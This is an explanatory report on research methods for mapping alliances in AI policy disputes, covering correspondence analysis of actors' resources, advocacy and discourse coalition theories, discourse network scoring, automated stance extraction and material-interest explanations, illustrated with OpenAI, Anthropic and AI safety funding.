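Suppose a map of AI organisations uses three variables: main source of funding, country, and whether the organisation trains models. Half of the organisations get most of their funding from corporations, 30% from the state and 20% from philanthropy. Two organisations that differ only in funding, one corporate and one philanthropic, have a squared distance of $(1/0.5+1/0.2)/3=(2+5)/3$, or 2.33. For a corporate and a state-funded organisation, it is $(2+3.33)/3$, or 1.78. Both pairs differ only in funding, but the first pair is further apart because philanthropic funding is rarer than state funding.

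Researchers divide by the shares because a rare property is more distinctive than a common one, but very rare properties can carry too much weight. If only 2% of the organisations lived on members' fees, the squared distance between one of them and a corporate-funded organisation would be $(2+50)/3$, or 17.3, and a few unusual organisations could determine the shape of the whole map. Researchers therefore often merge very rare categories or leave them out of the calculation.

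Points in 14 dimensions can't be plotted directly, so the program searches for the directions in which they spread out most. Politika explains this with a two-dimensional graph of the rates of homeownership and theatre-going in various occupations. As a line through the middle of the points turns away from the horizontal, the points projected onto it spread out, until at about 61 degrees they preserve 76.6% of the original variance. The line at that angle is the main axis. Each further axis runs at right angles to the earlier ones and captures as much of the remaining variance as possible.

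The program doesn't name the axes, so the researcher has to interpret them. For the ministers, the main axis ran from young, less wealthy people whom *Le Monde* had seldom mentioned to older, wealthier and better-known ones, which could be called "capital", "seniority" or something else. In Bourdieu's own studies, the main axis nearly always corresponded to the total amount of capital and the second to the mix of types of capital.

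The facts that shape the axes are called active variables. Stances are supplementary variables: the program places each stance according to the people who took it, without changing anyone's position. Politika treats rank the same way. Full and junior ministers both came out near the centre, so rank had little to do with the main differences in the data. If the signatories of an open letter come out near the centre, their resources probably don't explain why they signed, but if they cluster near one edge, the association between their resources and signing needs explaining.

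Closeness on such a map is easy to overinterpret. The categories "under 45" and "assets below €200,000" lie near each other, but three of the eight ministers under 45 had declared assets above that amount. Two of the ministers, Laurent Fabius and Michel Sapin, share a point because the table records no difference between them. OpenAI and Anthropic could easily share a point too if the researcher recorded only that both are American, are funded by corporate money and train frontier models.

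### What French economists' careers explained

The best model for linking actors' capital to the sides they take is *French economists and the symbolic power of (post-)national scopes of capital* (Schmidt-Wellenburg, 2023), a study of disputes between 2008 and 2021 over the euro crisis, French economic policy and the future of economics as a discipline. Schmidt-Wellenburg identified just over 600 economists from 21 open letters, opinion articles and commissions. He selected 144, giving priority to those who had started a letter or signed it early, and balanced the selection across political and scientific currents. He also used twenty long interviews to help find out who counted whom as a friend or an opponent.

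He then coded their CVs for academic capital, such as professorships and seats on doctoral committees; scientific capital, such as citations and journal editorships; and political and corporate capital, such as work for ministries and banks. This gave 86 active variables with 189 categories. He excluded categories held by fewer than 5% of the economists when calculating the axes.

The main axis reflected the amount of capital people held. The low end had lecturers and members of associations for heterodox economics, which rejects the dominance of mainstream, highly mathematical theory. Professors and people with British or American doctorates or links to central banks were at the high end. Another axis separated university careers from careers close to government and business. A much weaker one separated the guardians of the established French institutions from two groups of outsiders, the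 heterodox economists and some internationally successful ones.

Schmidt-Wellenburg placed the signatures on this map. One petition asked for a new section for "economy and society" in the Conseil national des universités, a national body that greatly influences academic careers. Its signatories came from the heterodox camp, which had little access to such bodies. The guardians of the French institutions and the internationally successful economists opposed the change, although they held partly different views of economics. He attributes their alliance to a common fear of losing control over who gets trained and appointed.

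The same well-resourced economists split over a labour law in 2016, when Jean Tirole initiated a letter supporting it and Thomas Piketty initiated one opposing it. Signatories of both letters came from the same region of the map, with modest differences. Supporters had more international careers and closer ties to business and politics, while opponents were more rooted in elite French universities and had somewhat less capital overall. Well-resourced actors can apparently unite against challengers and still disagree with one another over policy. OpenAI and Anthropic, which agreed on audits but disagreed on liability, may be a similar case.

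The match between careers and stances is less impressive for the petition than for the labour-law letters, because membership of AFEP, the heterodox association that published the petition, helped shape the axes. This made the petition likely to land near AFEP's members, an advantage the letters did not have. Benzécri's correction also raises the share of variance explained by the three axes from 17.2% to 68.1%. Uncorrected figures are always low in MCA because the coding spreads variance over many axes, but some statisticians think the correction overshoots.

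The study is also limited by its sample. All 144 economists had already taken a public position, and the selection deliberately covered the range from left to right. The study can therefore show that people who signed different letters had different careers, but not how many economists with the same careers signed nothing. Predicting who will sign the next letter would require that number.

### AI research as a field between fields

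Field studies of AI have so far relied mostly on interviews and observation. *A study of industry influence in the field of AI research* (Berman, Williams and Cohen, 2024) focuses on how university researchers deal with corporate money. It draws on interviews with 90 academics, 30 each from the United States, Britain and Australia, conducted between May 2022 and March 2023. All were affiliated with university networks that use "AI" to describe themselves.

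The interviewees described funders and universities that reward partnerships with industry, so a promotion can depend on arranging one. Some had changed their research agendas to suit companies, and others worried that the companies would lose interest. One humanities scholar described colleagues "rebranding themselves" as AI ethics researchers because money was available under that label. If this is common, a map that uses the label "AI ethics researcher" to identify people's convictions will sometimes reflect the available funding instead.

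Berman and colleagues call AI research an interstitial field, meaning one in the gaps between more established fields. It has no agreed definition of AI and no qualification that makes someone an AI researcher. In a later summary, Berman, Williams and Cohen (2025) argue that this vagueness is a strategy because it helps people move between disciplines and sectors. They add that recognition comes from affiliation with organisations respected in several fields, rather than from a qualification. Suchman argues that vagueness serves AI's promoters, but in this account it also serves a climate scientist or a lawyer seeking funding. The interviews cover only academics, and many took place before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so they may understate how strongly companies now influence universities.

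*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) reported that AI safety had no independent conference but had attracted interest from philanthropic organisations and industry leaders. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe what grew out of this as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They trace its roots to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort) and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. They examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. These practices recruit people and teach them what a good argument about AI looks like.

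In Bourdieu's terms, the community had money before it had much academic standing, and used the money to build its own ways of conferring recognition. A student could get career advice, a grant, a prize and an audience without going through a university department. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the researchers escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues also found that the community relied heavily on trust and reputation, and had more influence on policy than its small size would suggest. A summary of the study published by Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, attributes the continuing influence to members' jobs in the technology industry, academia and policy organisations.

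A few donors supplied the money for AI safety. In 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt the same year. Ahmed and colleagues report that the AI safety community remained strong. This is some evidence that it had already converted part of its economic capital into contacts, institutions and reputation, which can't be recovered in bankruptcy proceedings.

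Researchers outside AI safety notice that safety groups have more resources. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), experts discussed a venue that brings AI safety and AI ethics together, and felt that it still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". The remark fits other evidence that the two groups keep apart. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found little mixing between them in a network of over 6,000 papers. The remark doesn't show that money caused the separation.

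Philanthropy may no longer be the main source of AI safety funding. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a forum post, estimates that government funding overtook it around 2023 in what had been a "one-donor field", and that venture capitalists have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. An organisation's funding category could therefore change within a year or two, so a researcher would have to record the date of each classification. The post also reports that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, gets about 37 times the scientific attention that its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. Laboratories pay for much of this research themselves, and grant records miss that spending, so the figure is weak evidence against the idea that funding brings standing. The post's estimates are not peer reviewed and are more useful as leads to check than as data.

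Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community in depth and left out its critics. Field analysis also needs the critics, because positions exist only in relation to one another. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the American Sociological Association, covers more of the connections between organisations. It analyses technical safety experiments, maps who publishes with whom, and examines job advertisements. It finds that individual researchers with mixed credentials connect universities to companies, and describes AI safety as a "space between fields" in which universities, firms, nonprofits and governments exchange capital.

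A doctorate, a job at a frontier laboratory and a period in government may each matter a lot to one audience and little to another. This is awkward for an orthodox field analysis, which assumes that competitors roughly agree on what they are competing for and what counts as an advantage. Someone with all three resources could have more influence than someone with far more of any one, so a researcher should record combinations as well as amounts.

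### A map of AI safety actors

There appears to be no published MCA of the actors in an AI safety dispute, so the idea that capital predicts which side they take is largely untested, though the interviews make it plausible. For a dispute over a bill, the natural units would be organisations, because they are the ones that testify. The following variables would be a reasonable start.

| Resource | Possible categories | Records |
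|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | Corporate, philanthropic, state, members' fees | Accounts, tax filings, grant lists |
| Annual budget | Small, medium, large | Accounts, tax filings |
| Computing power | Owns it, rents it, has little | Company reports |
| Access to unreleased models | Builds them, tests them, none | Evaluation reports |
| Scientific standing | Low, medium or high citations of staff | Publication databases |
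| Leaders' careers | University, laboratory, government, campaigning, mixed | CVs |
| Official access | Advisory seat, consortium membership, none | Government membership lists |
| Public recognition | Few, some or many earlier press mentions | Newspaper archives |

All of these should date from before the dispute. Letters, testimony and election spending are ways of taking sides, so they belong with the stances that the researcher adds afterwards. Trade association membership is harder to classify. It brings contacts, which are a resource, but using it to build the map would repeat the problem with AFEP, because the association's testimony would appear near its members almost automatically.

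Frontier developers would be a problem for the map because they are so few. If five of 100 organisations build frontier models and access has only two categories, "builds" and "does not build", then with eight variables this difference adds $(1/0.05+1/0.95)/8$, or about 2.6, to the squared distance between a developer and any other organisation. The difference between corporate and philanthropic funding in the earlier example would add less than 0.9. The map would show a wide gap between the laboratories and everyone else, much of it due to how few laboratories there are. A researcher who treats the gap as real because hardly anyone can build such models is making a judgement about power, and should defend it openly.

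### Coding, boundaries and sudden changes of side

The boundary of the field affects the distances even between actors who have not changed. If 60 philanthropic campaign groups are added to the earlier example of 100 organisations, philanthropic funding covers half of the sample and corporate funding 31%, and the squared distance between the original corporate and philanthropic organisations falls from 2.33 to 1.73. A researcher who suspects that safety charities and laboratories are close could make them look closer by finding more charities. The fair way to draw the map is to try several plausible boundaries and report which distances stay about the same.

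Researchers have just as much choice over categories. The Italian sociologist Vilfredo Pareto proposed grading everyone's ability in their occupation, with 10 for the best lawyers and 1 for a lawyer without clients, and calling the top scorers the elite. Denord and colleagues object that the number of scales and grades remains up to the researcher. Multiple correspondence analysis (MCA) is far more sophisticated, but researchers using it still have to choose the categories.

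Two analyses of British political attitudes show how much results can depend on the choice of technique. The first applied multiple correspondence analysis (MCA) to eight questions from the 2016 European Social Survey, on subjects such as income differences, immigration and adoption by gay couples, with answers on five-point scales. The main axis ran from left-wing and liberal answers to right-wing and authoritarian ones. The second axis only separated strong opinions from moderate ones, so the points formed a horseshoe. The researchers concluded that class had little influence on political attitudes. A reanalysis used categorical principal components analysis, a related technique that can take the order of the answers into account. The horseshoe disappeared, economic attitudes separated from attitudes to immigration, and class had a considerable influence.

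Besides changing the technique, the reanalysis replaced the official occupational classes with a scheme that separates people rich in money from people rich in education. The link with class already looked stronger when the original MCA was rerun with that scheme. Some of the new differences are also small. The warning still applies to AI, because budgets, computing power and citations all run from low to high. An MCA of such variables could easily put the biggest laboratories and the smallest campaign groups together at one end of an axis and medium-sized organisations at the other. Someone might mistake this horseshoe pattern, which is an artefact of the method, for an alliance among the medium-sized organisations.

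Field analysis has most trouble explaining sudden realignments. OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on one Illinois bill and the same side on another about a month later. Their money, staff and contacts can't have changed much in between. A field analyst could reply that resources shape an actor's leanings across many disputes but don't determine its position in each one, as with the economists who united against a petition and divided over a labour law. That is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any two organisations differ in some resource, and after a quarrel an analyst can always find a difference that seems to explain it.

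Bourdieu thought that fields change gradually through internal struggles and the ageing of their members, and that outside crises can throw several fields into turmoil at once, as in France in May 1968. He also recognized that rebels are not always poor. In his lectures on the painter Édouard Manet, who broke the French Academy's rules, he argued that Manet's private income, academic training and excellent connections made the break possible. By analogy, one would expect some of the most effective critics of AI laboratories to be well-paid former employees. But neither account explains which side an actor will join in a particular month. The obvious difference between the two Illinois bills is in their provisions.

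## Grouping actors by the claims they make

Researchers who group actors by their claims start from the provisions of a bill. They break a dispute into specific claims, such as "outside auditors should check developers every year", and record who supports or rejects each one. They do not have to decide beforehand whether companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are allies.

Shared beliefs can also explain alliances between actors who have little else in common. Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies differ in their funding, staff and contacts, yet all three signed the September 2026 letter asking the Senate for binding safety standards. None of them sells AI models, so they seem to have no market to gain from such rules. People who believe that government should be able to stop the release of a dangerous model have a reason to work together on the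 next bill, even if its costs fall on different companies.

### Beliefs that outlast a single dispute

The advocacy coalition framework is the best-known version of this view. In *Evaluating the Advocacy Coalition Framework*, Jenkins-Smith and Sabatier present it as a causal theory and an alternative to the "stages heuristic", the textbook division of policymaking into successive steps. They designed it for disputes that combine conflicting goals, technical disagreement and several levels of government, a description that fits AI regulation reasonably well.

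Sabatier and Christopher Weible set out the theory in *Theories of the Policy Process* (Sabatier, 2007). It concerns what they call a policy subsystem, the people who regularly try to influence policy on one subject in one territory, such as water in California. These people include legislators, officials and lobbyists, as well as researchers and journalists who specialise in the subject. Modern policymaking is so complicated that people have to specialise to have any influence.

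Sabatier sorts participants' beliefs into three levels. Deep core beliefs are general convictions, such as those about human nature or how far to trust governments and markets. People acquire most of them in childhood and seldom change them. Policy core beliefs apply these convictions to a whole policy subsystem, and cover whose welfare counts, how serious the problem is, what causes it and who should have authority over it. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as the rules of one programme. In AI policy, a general distrust of markets would be a deep core belief. The view that government should decide when a model is safe enough to release would be a policy core belief, and a preference for evaluating models every year rather than every four months would be a secondary belief.

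A group's general politics do not determine its policy core beliefs. American conservatives usually prefer market solutions, but some support far more regulation of water pollution than of other problems because they think markets fail to control it. A researcher therefore has to find out what each group believes about AI specifically.

Allies share policy core beliefs, but opponents can still agree on secondary ones. Around Lake Tahoe, people were largely divided over whether to develop land or preserve it, but both sides might accept limits on building on steep slopes where erosion is severe, without becoming one coalition. Similarly, a laboratory and a campaign group that both want yearly audits may still be opponents if one hopes the audits will let development continue and the other hopes they will stop it.

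Coalitions should last for a decade or more because several psychological tendencies protect their shared beliefs. People filter new information through what they already believe, so members of opposing coalitions can read the same safety evaluation and both feel confirmed. They also remember defeats better than victories. This leads them to exaggerate their opponents' power and malice, which Weible and Nohrstedt call the "devil shift". People who feel threatened work more closely with their allies, and the conflict becomes harder to resolve. Major change then usually requires an event outside the subsystem, such as a change of government or an economic shock.

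Sabatier expects researchers to investigate what actors value and allows that some may be altruistic, whereas economists' models of politics tend to assume that actors pursue simple material interests. He also distinguishes people who judge an action by whether it follows the right rules from people who judge it by its consequences. A campaigner who thinks it wrong to build a system that might kill millions will not accept a laboratory's argument that a less careful rival would build it anyway. They disagree about what counts as a reason, which makes compromise harder.

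On this theory, OpenAI and Anthropic could belong to one coalition despite disagreeing over SB 3444, if liability is a secondary matter for both. But an analyst who assigns beliefs to levels after seeing who disagrees can make any disagreement fit the theory. The analyst should therefore set the levels beforehand, and should measure as many policy core beliefs as possible. In a Californian dispute over marine protected areas, commercial and recreational fishers both opposed the areas but disagreed about the causes of the problem. They formed separate groups within their coalition, which a researcher who asked only about the protected areas would have missed.

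AI policy may also be too young for the theory. In a mature subsystem, participants have long regarded themselves as a community of experts, and agencies, interest groups and research institutes have long had units that specialise in the subject. SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic AI risks, dates only from 2024. Ingold, Wiget and colleagues ask in *New issues on the agenda* whether core beliefs still outrank secondary ones when an issue is new, using four cases that include hydraulic fracturing and pesticide risks. The prediction of a decade's stability cannot yet be tested for frontier AI because the disputes have not lasted that long.

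### Sharing a story without coordinating

The Dutch political scientist Maarten Hajer defines a discourse coalition as a "group of actors who share a social construct" (quoted in Leifeld and Haunss, *Political discourse networks and the conflict over software patents in Europe*). A social construct is an interpretation of the world that people express in common storylines. Members try to impose their interpretation on others, but they need not have met or planned anything.

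One such storyline is that a few companies are racing to build something nobody can control, and that only government can stop them. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon would belong to the same discourse coalition if both told this storyline, but they would form an advocacy coalition only if they also coordinated.

In *Discourse Network Analysis*, Leifeld explains that advocacy coalitions and discourse coalitions call for different research designs. Advocacy coalitions span several policy proposals, so a researcher looking for them in AI policy would record positions on issues such as audits, liability and state laws. Discourse coalitions concern a single proposal and the reasons people give for and against it, so the researcher might study only audits and record whether people talk about catastrophe, cost or fairness. A study of one proposal tends to produce exactly two camps, because almost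 everyone in it is either for or against.

### From statements to scores

Discourse network analysis, which the political scientist Philip Leifeld developed, can find either kind of coalition. A coder reads newspaper articles, testimony or press releases and marks every statement in which an actor supports or rejects a claim. For each one, the coder records the actor, claim, stance and date.

The claims have to be concrete. In a study of German pensions, Leifeld recommends coding the proposal to tie pensions to the number of children a person has had, rather than a broad heading such as "family policies". It is just as important to record whether an actor supports or opposes each claim. Recording only topics would group opponents of an audit bill with its sponsors, because both often talk about audits.

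The researcher then counts, for each pair of actors, the claims on which they agree and those on which they disagree. A claim that an actor repeats within the same period counts only once, since journalists decide how often to quote someone. Silence on a claim counts as neither agreement nor disagreement.

Raw counts favour actors who talk a lot. Ministries and political parties make so many statements that they agree with nearly everyone at some point, and they end up in the middle of the network. Leifeld offers several corrections. One is to divide by the average number of claims the two actors use, and another is to subtract disagreements from agreements. Combining these two gives

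$$s(a,b)=\frac{A_{ab}-D_{ab}}{\tfrac{1}{2}(n_a+n_b)}$$

where $A_{ab}$ is the number of claims on which actors $a$ and $b$ agree, $D_{ab}$ is the number on which they disagree, and $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of claims on which each has taken a stance. The score is 1 if the actors have taken identical stances on the same claims and −1 if they have taken opposite stances on all of them.

Suppose a coder has recorded the following stances. "State laws stay" means that federal law should not override state laws, and "unrestricted open weights" means that developers may publish a model's parameters for anyone to use and modify.

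| Actor | Binding rules | State laws stay | Outside audits | Unrestricted open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 | + | + | + | none |
| Lab 2 | + | − | + | none |
| Safety group | + | + | + | − |
| Trade association | − | − | none | + |

Lab 1 and the safety group agree on three claims and disagree on none. Lab 1 has taken a stance on three claims and the safety group on four, an average of 3.5, so their score is 3/3.5, or 0.86. The two labs agree on two claims and disagree on one, which gives (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Lab 2 and the trade association agree about state laws but disagree about binding rules, so they score 0. Two actors who had never addressed the same claim would also score 0, so a separate network of disagreements helps distinguish the two cases.

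Lab 1 is therefore closer to the safety group than to its rival, Lab 2. But if the researcher leaves out the claim about state laws, the two labs agree on every remaining claim they have mentioned, so they score 1 and look like perfect allies. Lab 2's score with the trade association falls to −0.5. These scores change even though no actor has changed its position.

Leaving out audits instead would lower the two labs' score to 0. The score between Lab 1 and the safety group stays between 0.8 and 1 whichever single claim the researcher removes. Repeating this on real data would show which ties depend on one claim, and it takes almost no extra work once the coding is done.

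Researchers find coalitions by looking for groups whose members are more closely tied to each other than to outsiders. One widely used algorithm removes ties one at a time, starting with those that lie on the largest number of shortest paths between actors, until the network splits into groups. Researchers also hide ties below a cut-off strength to make diagrams readable. In the four-actor example, a cut-off of 0.5 leaves only the tie between Lab 1 and the safety group, while a cut-off of 0.25 also keeps Lab 2's ties to both. No rule of thumb exists for choosing a cut-off, so Leifeld uses cut-offs only for the drawings and runs the algorithm on the full network.

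Dates matter in long disputes because the same words can come to mean something else. Two actors who ask for higher emission standards twelve years apart may want quite different things if the standards have changed in between. Similarly, a call to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 concerned only the most advanced models in March 2023, but would now cover many ordinary ones. Researchers can account for this by linking only statements made within a set number of days of each other, or by giving less weight to statements made further apart.

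### Coalitions that changed within four years

The German pension study is evidence against the view that coalitions last for decades. Leifeld coded 7,249 newspaper statements by 246 organisations on 68 proposals between 1993 and 2001. In 1997 a single coalition of government bodies, parties, unions and employers dominated the debate. A rival coalition then formed around banks and insurance companies. By 2001 a growing number of actors had switched sides, the rival coalition dominated, and Germany had adopted a reform that introduced private pension measures.

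A defender of the advocacy coalition framework could reply that these organisations changed their minds only about policy instruments and kept their core beliefs. But scholars disagree about whether preferences about instruments are core beliefs. Leifeld treats them as part of the policy core, while Sabatier regards preferences about specific instruments as secondary if they affect only part of a subsystem. In AI policy, positions on audits and the fate of state laws are similarly hard to classify. A map based on these positions could change completely in a few years without showing that anyone's convictions had changed.

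### The defeat of software patents in Europe

Leifeld and Haunss used discourse networks to explain why the European Parliament rejected a directive on software patents in July 2005. The vote was 648 to 14 against, even though the European Commission, the Council and large firms such as Microsoft, Siemens and Nokia supported the directive. The opponents were mainly individuals, small companies and campaign groups.

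Leifeld and Haunss's study covers 124 newspaper articles from Germany, Britain, France and Poland, published between 1997 and 2005. They included every claim for which the article gave a reason, then removed 17 ambiguous claims, leaving 338. They coded each claim by its argument, such as the effect of patents on small firms, and by whether the speaker used that argument for or against patents.

Two coalitions appeared and stayed separate through three waves of press coverage. Pairs of opponents shared an average of 0.87 arguments and pairs of supporters 0.84, while pairs from different coalitions shared only 0.01. The coding scheme made a low figure between coalitions likely, because it counted two actors as agreeing only if they used an argument on the same side of the patent question. The average of 0.67 direct conflicts between pairs from different coalitions is more informative, because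 it shows that the two sides argued over the same subjects rather than each keeping to its own.

Opponents made most of the statements on the most common subjects, with 41 of the 55 about the competitiveness of small firms and 29 of the 47 about innovation. Supporters made more statements about the competitiveness of the European economy, 17 to the opponents' 7. The opponents' coalition was also larger, with 36 active members in the last wave compared with the supporters' 26, and its members linked a wider range of arguments, from monopolies to democratic procedure.

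Leifeld and Haunss conclude that this dominance of the debate was a key factor in the vote, because party discipline was weak and the issue had become highly political. This explanation is plausible, but one case cannot establish it. Members of the European Parliament also made 18.8% of the statements, so their own statements are part of the debate that is supposed to explain their vote.

The margin may also exaggerate the opponents' victory. The software industry spent €4 million in the last phase, and Leifeld and Haunss acknowledge that this possibly saved it from an amended directive that clearly banned software patents. Some patent supporters may therefore have been content to see the whole directive fail.

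A coding problem in this study would probably recur with AI. In the network for the full period, the German government and the European Parliament seemed to connect the two coalitions because journalists had attributed statements to "the government" or "the parliament" without saying who had made them. If a researcher coded every statement by an AI company's employees as the company's position, the network could show a false connection between the company and its critics.

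### How claims spread

Leifeld and Brandenberger (2024), in *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Policy Debates*, study how coalitions come to share claims. They propose that actors learn what to say by watching the debate, and reject the common view that policy preferences are more or less fixed. Using nine years of statements dated to the day, they estimate how earlier statements affect the chance that an actor will take a particular stance on a claim.

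Three mechanisms have been proposed for how actors take sides on a claim. In bonding, an actor adopts a claim from others with whom it already agrees on many points, because their judgement has been reliable so far. In bridging, an actor adopts a claim made by many others, each of whom has agreed with the actor on at least one other point. In repulsion, an actor takes the opposite side from those with whom it has clashed before.

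In the model, a statement's weight halves every 20 days, so a statement made 40 days ago has a quarter of the weight of one made today. To measure bonding, Leifeld and Brandenberger add up the weights of sets of three earlier statements. Suppose Lab 1 has not yet said anything about audits, the safety group has supported them, and both have supported binding rules. The three statements of support form one set, whose weight is the cube root of the product of their weights. If they are 20, 40 and 60 days old, their weights relative to a statement made today are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and the set's weight is 1/4.

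The bridging score is a proportion. If ten actors have each made one equally recent statement about audits, and four of them both supported audits and had previously agreed with Lab 1 on something else, Lab 1's bridging score for supporting audits is 0.4.

Leifeld and Brandenberger report that their data support all three mechanisms. Bonding makes coalitions more uniform, repulsion drives them apart, and bridging lets new ideas pass between them. These results are closer to Callon's account, in which alliances form during a controversy, than to a theory of coalitions with settled beliefs.

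They also give researchers another reason not to infer coordination from agreement, since actors could come to make the same claims just by reading the news. But statements alone cannot show that this happened, because two groups that met in private would produce much the same sequence of statements, as would two groups that reacted to the same event without noticing each other.

### Letting software read the news

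Coding by hand is slow, so most studies have relied on small samples. In *Automated extraction of discourse networks from large volumes of media data*, Angst, Müller and Walker (2025) automated the work for debates about sustainable transport in Zürich. They processed over a million paragraphs from slightly under two million newspaper articles, covering 12 years. Their software identifies organisations, classifies the beliefs under discussion and uses a large language model to detect each organisation's stance.

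In a comparison with passages coded by hand, the software recovered the basic structure of the network well, provided that its results were combined over longer periods. Newspapers report the same position many times, and organisations rarely reverse it, so occasional mistakes cancel out. If software identifies a stance correctly 75% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority result from five statements will be right about 90% of the time.

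Combining results does not help if the software makes the same mistake every time. OpenAI backed the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act without endorsing the whole bill, and software that missed this distinction in one article would probably miss it in the next. Combining results over a long period can also hide a real change of position, such as OpenAI's later correction about SB 3444. Errors may also affect some actors more than others. In earlier work that Angst and colleagues review, a partly automated method captured the most active participants in a debate but was less successful with those at the edges. In an AI dispute, such a method might capture OpenAI but miss a small union.

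*Stakeholder Suite* (Chenene, Rouhier and colleagues, 2025) gives more detailed figures for a tool from the energy company ENGIE that maps disputes over renewable energy projects. Three annotators labelled 350 arguments as for, against or neutral towards one project. The software's F1 score, which combines how many of its labels are correct with how many of the true cases it finds, averaged 0.77 for arguments grouped by actor and 0.76 for those grouped by topic. An earlier study of different material estimated human performance at 0.81.

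For arguments grouped by actor, the F1 was 0.94 for opposition but only 0.63 for support, a gap that the average doesn't show. The software missed 40% of the supportive arguments, so a map based on its labels would underestimate the ties among the project's supporters. Chenene and colleagues also used a language model to check whether each argument was backed by its sources. It caught 75% of the bad arguments but rejected 55% of the good ones.

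### Coalitions between simulated actors

In *GPS-BENCH* (September 2026), Le, Bui and colleagues went beyond extracting statements and simulated the actors themselves. They gave language models the dated public records of companies, governments and other bodies, and had them respond to a law or policy. Each simulated actor could propose joint action to a named partner. If the partner also proposed joint action with that actor, without having seen the first proposal, they counted the pair as a coalition.

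Across 15 laws and policies, the simulated actors made 74 proposals. Fourteen of these matched, forming seven coalitions. One was between Anthropic and OpenAI on SB 1047, and another between Anthropic and the governor of California on SB 53.

This shows only that language models with access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's records treated each company as a plausible partner for the other, not that the two cooperated on SB 1047. The models may also have learned about the real events during training, and dating the records cannot prevent that.

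Le and colleagues compare one of the coalitions with the historical record. The simulated Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed working with the other on the NAIRR pilot, a federal programme that gives researchers access to computing power. In reality, Nvidia committed $30 million to the pilot and Microsoft $20 million. But six firms made parallel commitments, and the record contains no bilateral agreement between these two. A network built from the historical record would therefore link each company to the government programme but not to the other.

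The results also depend on the researchers' instructions. None of 77 simulated coalitions among 13 actors crossed the divide between the United States and China. When Le and colleagues told the actors to reach across it, 37 of 72 coalitions did. Simulating actors separately also does not necessarily improve predictions. A single model that saw all the information predicted whether a policy would help or harm each actor with an average F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.65 for separately simulated actors and 0.70 after those actors had exchanged three rounds of messages.

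A simulation might still suggest where to look for an alliance, for instance by leading a researcher to request meeting records for two organisations that nobody had connected. The tie belongs on a map only once the researcher finds evidence of it outside the simulation.

### Strategic statements and reliable coding

Actors choose their public statements for effect, so a map of claims may reflect public relations more than belief. This matters less for discourse coalitions, which are defined by what people say in public, because other actors respond to those statements whatever the speaker privately thinks. If a laboratory endorses audits insincerely, the sponsors of an audit bill can still quote the endorsement. Insincerity is a bigger problem for claims about advocacy coalitions, whose members are supposed to hold the same beliefs.

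Comparing an actor's statements over time and between audiences helps identify insincere positions. An actor that contradicts itself risks being accused of double standards, so an insincere position should be harder to maintain over several years than in one press release. Interviews are an alternative, but some people decline them, and Leifeld warns that those who accept may misremember old alliances or reinterpret them with hindsight.

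Correcting for what actors never say in public is harder. Leifeld and Haunss assume that claims missing from newspapers matter less because most decision-makers do not see them. This is doubtful for AI bills, since companies can talk to decision-makers directly. New York's legislature dropped its audit requirement during months of negotiation that a map of newspaper statements would largely miss.

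Newspapers favour well-funded organisations, and the American habit of balanced reporting can make a small coalition look as large as its opponent. Legislative testimony isn't filtered by journalists, but it includes only people whom legislators invite. A researcher could reduce these problems by sampling newspapers with different politics and checking whether the same groups appear in testimony.

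Researchers test the coding by having two people code the same documents separately. If the results match, the definitions are probably clear enough for others to repeat the work. Some matches will be due to chance, though. Two coders who each mark 80% of statements as supportive at random would agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the coders actually agree on 90% of the statements, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.69.

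A high kappa does not show that the list of claims was well chosen. Two coders could fill in the four-actor table identically, and the labs' score would still be 0.33 or 1 depending on whether the list included state laws. Coders usually have to build this list as they read, so it can depend on which documents they read first. Leifeld recommends reading documents in random order and revising earlier codes as the list develops.

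Even a well-chosen list of claims does not show why an actor supports or opposes each one. A laboratory that supports audits because it fears a catastrophe gets the same plus sign as one that supports them because smaller rivals could not afford audits.

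## Explaining alliances by material interest

Researchers who explain alliances by interest expect actors to side with whoever helps them make money, avoid a cost or hold off a competitor. On this view, the beliefs actors state publicly often reflect their material needs.

Material interest can explain alliances even if nobody is lying. Developing frontier models takes a great deal of outside investment, and a company whose leaders kept giving up profits on principle would struggle to raise it. Leaders who sincerely believed that the profitable course was also the right one wouldn't have that difficulty. After enough funding rounds, most of the surviving companies would be run by people whose convictions suit the business. A researcher could then interview these leaders, find them all sincere, and still predict their alliances better from the companies' financial accounts than from the interviews.

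Costs also vary from bill to bill, while careers and core beliefs change slowly. Material interests can therefore explain abrupt realignments, which field analysts struggle to account for.

### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

The economist George Stigler made the classic case for this view in 1971, arguing that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit because a government can pay them subsidies, keep new firms out, hold back substitutes and fix prices. Suppose a rule brings five firms $10 million each and costs ten million customers $5 each. Each firm would gain from spending several million dollars to get the rule, but hardly any customer would spend an afternoon trying to stop it. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways mostly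 carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

Regulatory capture now has broader meanings. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who describes it as the process "through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". By that definition, a safety charity that gets its bill passed has engaged in regulatory capture. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use a stricter definition, under which a policy must go against the public interest and result from industry influence, so lobbying that fails or improves a law does not count.

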